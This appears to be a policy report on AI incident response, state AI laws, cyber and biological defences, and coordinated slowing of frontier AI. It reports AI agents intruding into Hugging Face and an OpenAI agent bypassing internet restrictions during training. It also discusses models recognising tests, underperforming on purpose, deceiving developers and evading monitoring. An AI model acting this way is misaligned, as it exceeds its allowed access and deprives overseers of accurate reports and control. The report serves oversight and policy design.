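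The drawback is that the second team would wrongly dismiss 1.8 of the 18 real events. If the lighter step does nothing to stop an event, an immediate halt is still the better policy whenever stopping one event is worth more than about 436 units, or 44 halts. Preventing a catastrophe could easily be worth that much. So the lighter step has to limit the damage by itself, and the plan should name some alarms that trigger an immediate halt. The second check also has to be independent of the first. If both teams use the same test and the model has learned to recognise it, the second team's result adds very little information.

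### Deciding, containing and recovering

Somebody needs the authority to act on the assessment. Under SB 53 and SB 315, the main sanction is a fine that the Attorney General has to seek in court. Neither law lets an official order a company to disconnect a model. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement lists owners, addresses and contact persons, which a developer with a dangerous model can also provide. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

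New York may be able to go further, because its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act. Elsewhere, an order to shut down a model would need another legal basis, such as a general emergency statute. Officials should find out in advance which law applies, who may sign the order and how a company could challenge it in court.

In practice, containment depends on the developer. A company can isolate a system, revoke its passwords or take it offline within minutes, as long as the model runs only on the company's own servers. The company may hesitate if the alarm could be false and its rivals will carry on. A trigger agreed in advance helps because the company has already accepted the consequences of acting and doesn't have to argue about them during the emergency.

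To halt AI development across the whole industry, governments would need something like the "Off Switch" that Barnett and Scher propose. The *Summary* from MIRI, where they both work, says that building one could take years. It also warns that a calamity may come without a "warning shot", an earlier AI disaster that persuades governments to agree on a pause. Even if there is a warning shot, governments that start building the switch only afterwards won't yet be able to halt development.

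Recovery gets the least attention. The reporting duties require notifying the state but not the victim, so a hospital or company damaged by an AI system may not learn what happened from the report. Reports are also exempt from public records laws, and the yearly summaries will contain only anonymous, combined information. A detailed report could help the next attacker, which is a good reason to keep it confidential, but other organisations with the same weakness need to know about it sooner than a yearly summary allows.

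### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and it covers such attacks poorly. Under that law, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage counts as a critical safety incident only if the agents also deceived their own developer, not just the victim.

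Even if agents get around their developer's monitoring, the company can ask whether this happened during a test designed to provoke it. A hacking test probably would not count, since it is meant to show whether a model can hack, not whether it deceives the people running the test. But the California Legislature left room to argue that it does count, and a company that has to decide within days whether to report will be tempted to make that argument.

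An attack of this kind also splits the evidence between two companies. The victim can see an intrusion without knowing who is behind it, while the developer has records of what its agents did but may not realise that they have reached somebody else's systems. A victim could alert California through the public reporting form the state must offer, but the state only has to review reports from developers. It also could not have ordered the agents' removal under SB 53. The companies themselves decided to pause after the incidents.

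Two changes would address most of this. Rules could require developers to report whenever one of their models enters a system without permission, whatever the damage, and to tell the victim at the same time. This would produce many more reports, but most would be minor, and a graduated response makes the increase tolerable because a minor report needs only a quick check.

The intrusion into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took place on 18 June 2026, and the government received a report of it on 10 September, 84 days later. California requires developers to report incidents within 15 days, and New York and Illinois require it within 72 hours. A developer that reported an incident 84 days after it happened could still meet all three deadlines if it discovered the incident on day 82 and had no earlier reason to suspect one.

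A shorter reporting deadline can only reduce the delay between discovery and report. To shorten the time before discovery, a law has to require monitoring, for example by making developers record what their agents do on outside systems and review those records every few days. An official who investigates such a case should establish when the intrusion began, when somebody first noticed it, when the responsible company understood it, and when each authority heard about it, because a single figure of 84 days does not show which stage was slow.

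The case also shows that state laws are poorly suited to incidents abroad. California's emergency office may pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but no one is required to inform the country concerned. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The developer itself must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A direct line between governments, like the US-China incident channel, would help only if the government with information to share had received a report in the first place.

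### A warning system modelled on bank regulation

The state laws deal with one company and one incident at a time. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank supervisors similarly checked individual banks and overlooked the risks building up across all of them. In July 2026, Mehta proposed borrowing the remedy from Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the crisis. The proposal covers AI that companies use internally. One of its two layers brings reports to people who can respond, and the other tightens safeguards as risk grows.

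In the reporting layer, company test teams, outside researchers and government evaluators send a government coordinator structured reports of dangerous capabilities, stolen models, hidden backdoors and signs that a model is trying to copy itself or avoid oversight. A report doesn't require that anyone has been harmed, so this system gives much earlier warning than the state laws do. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and passes each to the standing group for cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group has agreed in advance on its first measures, such as isolating a network or revoking access, and on when to alert the National Security Council.

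The coordinator also looks for patterns that no single company can see. For example, the same jailbreak (a trick that defeats a model's safeguards) might work against two companies' systems in the same period because they built on similar models, or several companies might cross a danger threshold at about the same time.

The second layer sets the strength of safeguards with three measures. Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two factors between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for its reach into other systems:

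ECAR = C × A × R

A hypothetical model with C = 100 and A = 0.8 scores 8 while it runs in a nearly sealed laboratory with R = 0.1. If the company connects it to most of its internal systems and R rises to 0.6, the score rises to 48, although the model itself has not changed. Mehta would set a minimum for R so that a very capable model never counts as harmless because it runs in a sandbox.

Cumulative red-team hours count how long experts have tried to make the model misbehave. Each hour carries a weight for the tester's independence and another for access:

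CRTH = Σ (hours × independence × access)

Mehta suggests an access weight of 1 for testers who can examine the model's internals and 0.2 for those who can only send it questions. Under these weights, 1,000 hours of fully independent testing count as 1,000 with full access but 200 through questions alone, which gives a company a reason to grant outside testers more access. Mehta calls the weights placeholders. The formula has no term for the tester's skill, though Mehta says skill should count.

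The alignment robustness score, also between 0 and 1, measures how consistently a model behaves safely under hostile prompts and on long tasks. A high compute-at-risk, few testing hours or a low robustness score would lead to tighter controls, such as restrictions on the model's tools, slower deployment or more audits. The controls would also tighten when the whole sector advances quickly and relax when it slows, much as banks must hold more capital in a credit boom. Most adjustments would follow recent trends over weeks or months, but a failed danger test could tighten the controls immediately. The false-alarm calculation supports this kind of graduated response.

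Autonomy and reach are measured relative to the most advanced system in the sector. If every company's models become twice as autonomous, the autonomy factors therefore stay the same, and the sum across the sector doesn't show the build-up that the system should detect. Mehta partly compensates by also tracking test results and danger thresholds, but a fixed scale for autonomy would be simpler. The robustness score may also be too high for a model that recognises when it is being tested, a problem that Mehta acknowledges for evaluations in general.

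Companies could also manipulate the numbers, as banks have done by choosing favourable assumptions for their risk models. Under the Basel rules, a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets therefore may not fall below 72.5% of the standard calculation. Mehta proposes standard tables for the AI factors and would make companies disclose their own figures alongside the standard ones. The comparison with banking has limits, because auditors have no equivalent of a balance sheet for checking an AI model's capabilities, and there is no equivalent of a central bank's loan to a failing bank once an AI system has spread out of control.

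Mehta also warns that a government could abuse the coordinator, for example by demanding backdoors or punishing companies that have fallen out of favour. The proposed safeguards include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, court review, and an expiry date for the system unless the legislature renews it. The plan should include these from the start, because a hostile government could inherit a reporting system that companies had joined voluntarily.

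The reporting layer looks closer to practical use than the numerical buffers. It needs a secure channel, a few expert groups and agreed first steps, and a government could begin with volunteers. The buffers depend on measurements that nobody can yet make reliably, and figures set too early could give false assurance.

### Rehearsing the response

Mehta's system is untested, and Mehta plans to try it in exercises before anyone relies on it. One team would play an attacker, such as an insider trying to smuggle out a model, while another team responds. Observers would measure how long the responders take to rank the report, how many of the agreed measures they carry out, how long the intruder stays in the system and how well they inform others. Mehta would compare teams using the new system with teams following existing procedures. If the times do not improve, the extra reporting is not worth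 the effort.

A government can run a simpler exercise without waiting for such a system. The organiser hands officials a report that an AI agent entered a public health portal 84 days ago and is still active. They have to name the person who can order its removal, cite the law that allows this, reach the developer at night, and decide what to tell patients. Any step that nobody can complete is a gap in the response. Some rounds should use a false alarm, and the officials should not know which. At the error rates in the calculation above, they would face more than five false alarms for every real one, so they need to practise standing down as well as shutting systems off.

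## Strengthening defences against AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks

Stronger defences make attacks fail or do less damage, whereas incident response starts once an attack is under way. These defences matter more as dangerous capabilities spread. Because open models keep improving, restrictions on access only delay that spread, and their value depends largely on what defenders build in the meantime. Cyber defence consists mostly of finding and fixing software flaws. Biological defence also needs laboratories, factories and stockpiles, which take longer to build.

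### How long the head start lasts

The newest estimate of the head start in cybersecurity is six to seven months. It comes from the research group Epoch AI, which combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the best open model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as high on this index as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

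The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly smaller gap in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. The easiest 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, then the best open model, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as the strongest closed models from four months earlier.

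The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. A full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. The open models' safeguards barely interfered. But the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

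CAISI also rated GLM-5.2's cyber capabilities as on par with those of a closed model from February 2026, but the gap looks wider on the hardest work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint tests in which leading US models achieved full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, achieved none. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks in general understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

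If open models lag by six to seven months, they would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and considered too dangerous for general release, in October or November 2026. But Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, so open models that follow the trend would catch up around the middle of 2027. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models between December 2026 and June 2027. Defenders should therefore assume that their head start is nearly over. They may still have time to fix the worst flaws in widely used programs, but not to replace every outdated system.

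### Early access for defenders

Anthropic tried to use the head start by giving Mythos Preview to defenders first. Its programme, Project Glasswing, began with about 50 organisations that maintain widely used software. In June it added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare systems. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

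In roughly the first month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a later total of at least 129,000 verified flaws of all kinds between April and July, based on a survey of some of the partners. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing into a programme with three levels of access. The lowest covers defensive work such as analysing malicious software, and the middle adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems. The highest has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet that group.

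OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, reaches more organisations indirectly. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), most defenders use a general model with some restrictions lifted, and those who pass stricter checks get a more permissive version. Security companies can also build the general model into their products, so their customers benefit without access to the model itself. This suits a small bank or a town council, which could hardly run such a model safely on its own.

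Under both programmes, a private company largely decides who gets a head start, which repeats the conflict over restricted access on a smaller scale. Outside organisations still benefit when a partner repairs software they also use, but they get no such help with old or unusual software that no partner has examined.

### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

Users remain exposed to flaws that defenders have found but not repaired. By May, outside firms and Anthropic had checked 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos Preview flagged in open-source software, the freely shared code inside most commercial products, and about 91% were real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on Bruce Schneier's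 blog, complained that almost nothing had been fixed and that outsiders could not check the data.

The backlog then grew. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 reported findings by November, of which Anthropic's records marked 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives a more favourable count from Anthropic, with 629 confirmed fixes for 5,087 flaws, which still leaves about seven in eight without a confirmed fix. The two counts use different totals, and both may miss repairs that projects made without announcing them.

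Most open-source projects lack the people to keep up. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard in which 94% of the widely used projects studied had fewer than ten developers writing over 90% of the new code. Through Patch the Planet, OpenAI has paid security experts check each finding, remove duplicates and test a repair before the maintainers see it. A later overview, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, lists 1,885 findings in 65 projects and 661 patches. Maintainers accepted 458 patches, equal to 69% of the patches and 24% of the findings. The comparison with Glasswing is rough because these are OpenAI's own figures, from projects under expert review, but it suggests that a tested repair helps maintainers more than another report.

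Anthropic has also tried sending bug reports without human review, but only to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Automated patching works better where an organisation owns the code and can approve changes itself. Anthropic's tool for businesses helped companies patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

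Researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, but these deadlines are getting shorter. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a limit of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others from January 2027. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, will move to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Both organisations argue that if one AI model can find a flaw, an attacker's model will probably find it soon too. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins objects that maintainers will eventually "burn out and give up". A shorter deadline puts pressure on large companies that have been slow to act, but it doesn't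 give volunteer maintainers any more time to work on fixes. Anthropic plans to send a patch where possible and to agree on separate timetables for systems that are hard to update.

Developers can also make flaws harder to reach without finding each one. Anthropic's researchers examined 25 open-source projects for features needlessly exposed to strangers and for settings that cancelled each other's protection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that changes to OpenSSH, a standard tool for remote access, cut the code that users can reach before logging in by about a fifth. Such changes protect against undiscovered flaws, so they may be a better use of a maintainer's time than fixing another hundred minor flaws.

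### Hospitals and other small organisations

A patch protects a computer only once someone installs it. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Organisations often delay installing a patch because it can crash a system or require them to switch it off. An hour offline can force a hospital to postpone treatment.

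Attackers can also use a published patch to find the flaw it fixes. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox patches into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Suppose an attacker needs one day after publication to develop an attack, and a hospital needs 42 days to test and install the patch. The hospital is then exposed for 41 days. Writing the patch a week sooner would not shorten this period, but halving the time the hospital takes to test and install it would cut the exposure to 20 days.

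Small organisations therefore need help installing patches at least as much as they need help finding flaws. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. This pays for access to AI, but a hospital also needs spare equipment, staff to test updates, and somebody on duty when an update goes wrong. A shared regional team could serve many hospitals, trying each patch on a test system before installing it on the wards. The team could also separate old devices that can't be patched from the rest of the network.

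Some basic measures help whichever flaw an attacker uses. Anthropic points to existing advice from US and British agencies, which includes requiring a second proof of identity at login, tightening default settings and keeping full logs. A funder should measure how many days the organisations it supports take to install patches for serious flaws and how quickly they can restore their systems from backups, since the number of flaws found indicates little about either.

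### Whether defence wins in the long run

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak argues that AI will eventually favour defenders, partly by giving hospitals and city halls cheap help. He also traces much of today's insecurity to costs that AI could reduce. Companies put programmers to work on new features rather than repairs because features sell, but if programming becomes almost free, they can do both. AI could also make formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires, practical for large programs. Such proofs can rule out whole classes of flaw. If defenders have far more compute than criminals, they can also search their own systems more thoroughly. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that organisations may find and patch flaws in their suppliers' software without waiting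 for the supplier.

The main objection, which Barak partly accepts, is that attackers may adopt AI first. A criminal can try a new tool immediately without worrying about crashing the victim's computer, while a defender has to get approval, run tests and keep the service running. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* relays the argument that hospitals cannot match a ransomware crew's ability to change tactics in a week. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reports that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, have in effect concluded that they can no longer keep powerful hacking tools from malicious users.

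The evidence so far on AI-enabled cyberattacks is inconclusive. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding. That is reassuring about those flaws, but the count excludes any that attackers found themselves. Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face, for example, used GLM-5.2 while fending off OpenAI's agents.

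Both sides can be right about different periods. Barak's argument is strong for new software from a well-funded company, which can check its code before release and update it automatically, but much weaker for a 15-year-old hospital scanner whose manufacturer has closed. How bad the transition gets depends heavily on how many such unsupported systems are still in use when capable open models are released.

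### What AI adds to the biological threat

Barak regards biological attacks as harder than cyberattacks because they require materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that AI models outperformed experts with doctorates on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. This leaves open whether a beginner could use a model's advice to do the work successfully.

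A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and the internet and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, so the models did not measurably help novices finish it.

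The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76, too few for a firm conclusion. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, so the result is compatible with AI almost doubling the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant.

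The trial is good evidence that access to a mid-2025 chatbot did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers. It is much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026, which are more capable and can guide a user through longer work. It also doesn't cover trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared. Governments should fund one regularly, because planners otherwise have to infer practical danger from written tests.

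### Defences against engineered pathogens

The first defence is to make dangerous material harder to obtain. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can compare each order with a database of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Many companies do this voluntarily, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't.

Laws on screening synthetic DNA orders were still patchy in early 2026. A 2024 US framework told recipients of federal research funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. In early 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening mandatory. British guidance from 2024 is voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the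 member states must approve. A good law would cover every seller and the makers of desktop DNA printers, and would have inspectors place test orders to check that the screening works.

If prevention fails, early detection limits the spread. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from air travellers, which may reveal an outbreak before doctors recognise it. If infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier means that 1/32 as many people have been infected when the response begins. Funding for this monitoring is vulnerable to cuts because the work seems to produce nothing in years without an outbreak. The White House's budget proposal for 2026 would have cut funding for the national sewage monitoring programme from about $125 million to $25 million.

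Protective equipment can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the US national stockpile held about 12 million N95 respirators, well under 1% of the 3.5 billion that officials thought a severe pandemic might require. Reusable respirators would be easier to stockpile because each can replace many disposable masks. Planners should first supply the people who keep hospitals, power and food deliveries running, and let them practise with the equipment.

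The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international funder, wants to cut this to 100 days, which would require prototype vaccines for each major family of viruses, factories on standby and trial plans that regulators have approved in advance. In August 2025, however, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, even though mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to adapt to a new virus.

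Even if a vaccine were ready within 100 days, people would have to rely on detection and protective equipment for the first three months. These also help against natural pandemics, so the money spent on them would not be wasted if nobody ever used AI to make a pathogen.

### Who pays

Those who could prevent an attack often don't bear the harm. As Barak points out, a flaw costs a software company nothing until somebody exploits it, and even then the loss often falls on others. Hospitals face a similar problem. Suppose a $300,000 upgrade would save a hospital $200,000 in expected losses and save its patients and neighbouring hospitals another $500,000. The upgrade is worthwhile for society, but the hospital would lose $100,000 by paying for it alone. A grant of slightly more than $100,000 would make the upgrade worthwhile for the hospital too.

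Grants suit hospitals and volunteer software maintainers, who can't easily pass on the cost of better security. Fines alone would do little to improve security at a volunteer project or a town council with no money to spend. Commercial software makers can raise their prices, so the law can reasonably hold them to a higher standard. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of digital products to handle flaws and supply security updates. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027.

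AI developers have a reason to contribute, since their models help both attackers and defenders find more security flaws. OpenAI lists $17 million in credits and direct support for open-source security, in addition to its $1 billion in subsidised access. This is useful, but the company chooses the amount and can stop paying, and the subsidy lasts six months while a hospital's equipment may last fifteen years. A levy on large developers would provide steadier funding if an independent body spent the money and could use it for staff and equipment as well as AI services.

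In biology, governments will have to pay for most of the preparation, because nobody can sell a vaccine for a disease that does not exist yet, and a factory on standby earns nothing. Governments can give manufacturers a reason to keep this capacity through long-term contracts that pay them to be ready and include unannounced tests of how fast they can start production. DNA sellers can pay for their own screening, provided the law also requires it of their competitors.

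## Getting competing companies to slow down together

Better defences take time to build, and the pace of the leading AI companies determines how much time there is. The heads of several of these companies say the industry should slow down. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

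A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only with a safety level just below *s* − *D*. The rival compares two payoffs:

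- If it undercuts the leader and wins, it gets about *s* − *D*.
- If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*).

The rival gains by undercutting when *s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. As long as that holds, the leader has to drop some precautions to stay ahead and the rival undercuts again, until *s* = *D*/*e* and the rival has nothing more to gain. If *D*/*e* is 1 or more, the leader can take every precaution without being undercut.

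For a lead of 0.2, the risk of disaster is therefore 80% at *e* = 1, 50% at *e* = 0.4 and zero at *e* = 0.2. At *e* = 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. The rival would need a safety level of just under 0.3 to win, which would give it slightly less than the 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 it already gets by staying behind. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule for the leader's safety.

In this model, halving the enmity between teams helps as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. More teams make the race more dangerous. If capabilities vary randomly between 0 and 1 and enmity (*e*) is 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. The risk is lower, at 50% and 80%, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They call the added risk from knowing capabilities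 a curse of too much information.

In this highly simplified model, teams choose their safety level once, so nobody can pause, watch the others and respond. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and all teams feel the same enmity. The model explains why teams are under pressure to cut corners, but it cannot show whether an agreement to resist that pressure would last.

### What later models change

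*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed at every moment. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed pace slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

If this risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down even when its rival does not. At levels in between, racing and pacing are both stable. The firms would earn more by pacing together, but neither can get there alone. A public agreement could then help even if nobody can enforce it, because each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

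Such an agreement depends on how quickly a firm notices cheating. With the paper's illustrative profit figures and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm and open racing 0.345. A firm that races in secret gets 0.382 if its rival finds out after 0.3 units of time, but 0.410 if that takes a full unit. Cheating is worth more than pacing once detection takes longer than about 0.61 units. These units don't correspond to calendar time, but the result explains why Fudenberg and Koh want companies to be open about the models they use internally.

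Teams in the older model can use information only to decide how much safety to give up, but these firms can also use it to respond to a broken promise. This explains the apparent contradiction with the curse of too much information.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a race between three companies from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the base case, each company spends half its compute on capability research, the race takes 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. If all three followed a rule designed to maximise their joint value, the race would take 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 6%. A milder rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months would reduce the probability to 47%.

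If only one company adopts the slow pace, the others reduce their research share from 50% to 35% of compute. The probability of catastrophe then falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one under the common rule. Companies race mainly for the commercial prize for coming first, and to a lesser extent because each ignores the losses its speed may inflict on the others.

These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If racing instead carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to about 4%, which is a much smaller gain. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not last, while Fudenberg and Koh find that it sometimes would. In Gan's model, companies choose their research share once and cannot punish cheating later. Real companies can change course within weeks, so Gan is probably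 too pessimistic about cooperation between companies that can observe one another.

### What a pause has to specify

People who call for a pause may want to pause different activities. One is training new base models, which takes months and a very large number of chips. Another is post-training, which turns a base model into a useful assistant or agent. The others are capability research, the search for better methods for both kinds of training, and deployment, which makes the result available to customers. A company can often get around a limit on one of these activities by doing more of another.

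| What stops | What continues | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Training of new base models | Post-training, research, sales | Spend the spare compute on post-training older models |
| Post-training | Base models, research, sales | Stockpile base models and finish them later |
| Capability research | Safety research, sales | Describe capability work as safety work |
| Deployment | All training and internal use | Use the new model inside the company |

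Elon Musk's response to the 2026 proposals came closest to suggesting a deployment pause. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would help prevent misuse but do little about loss of control, because a company could still use an unreleased model to build its successor. It would also make cheating harder to notice, since rivals would see less of what each company has.

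Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett offer the most developed procedure in *Coordinated Pausing*. Evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have investigated the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. A company or regulator could turn this into five steps:

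1. Name the activity that stops and the size above which the limit applies.
2. Choose a trigger, such as a failed test for a dangerous capability.
3. Give an outside body access to compute records and the power to declare that the trigger has occurred.
4. Write down what evidence ends the pause and who judges it.
5. Restart in stages, with a limit on research compute at each stage.

A pause with a known starting date gives companies a reason to start their largest training runs just before it. The agreement can prevent this by covering every run that began after the talks were announced. If test results trigger the pause instead, companies have no known date to plan around, but they are tempted to avoid the test or make a model underperform. The outside body should therefore choose the tests and their timing.

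The rush after a pause is harder to prevent. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out that compute keeps growing during a pause. In Gan's base case, compute doubles every six months, and the research it supports doubles in speed every year. If the companies paused for 12 months at the start and then returned to full speed, 18 months of development would take only about 11, so the pause would delay the most capable AI by roughly five months. Safety researchers would start with an extra year, but by the end, where Gan places most of the danger, they would have only those five extra months. The staged restart therefore matters as much as the pause.

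### Company promises and pauses in 2026

Voluntary restraint was unlikely to achieve much. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused training in response.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the leader's rule in the race model, where the leader takes less care when its lead is smaller.

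OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after the summer's security incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of post-training and a longer hold on its largest planned run, which restarted on 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training. The company then stopped other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

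These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop expensive work at short notice, but weaker evidence that it would stop for the sake of others. Each company was responding to problems in its own systems and decided for itself when to resume, and most of the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks.

Many people inside the industry want something broader. In a July statement, senior employees of several leading companies admitted "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which urges the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI. Neither text commits any company to slowing down.

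In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Under his proposal, companies would first admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a global arrangement. He hopes to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, but does not want to halt training. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk expressed support the same day.

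The companies' investments suggest that they will not slow down. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August. A company with such commitments needs fast revenue growth to pay for them. METR's inside review of Anthropic also shows no sign of a slowdown, although it covers only the first weeks after the essay.

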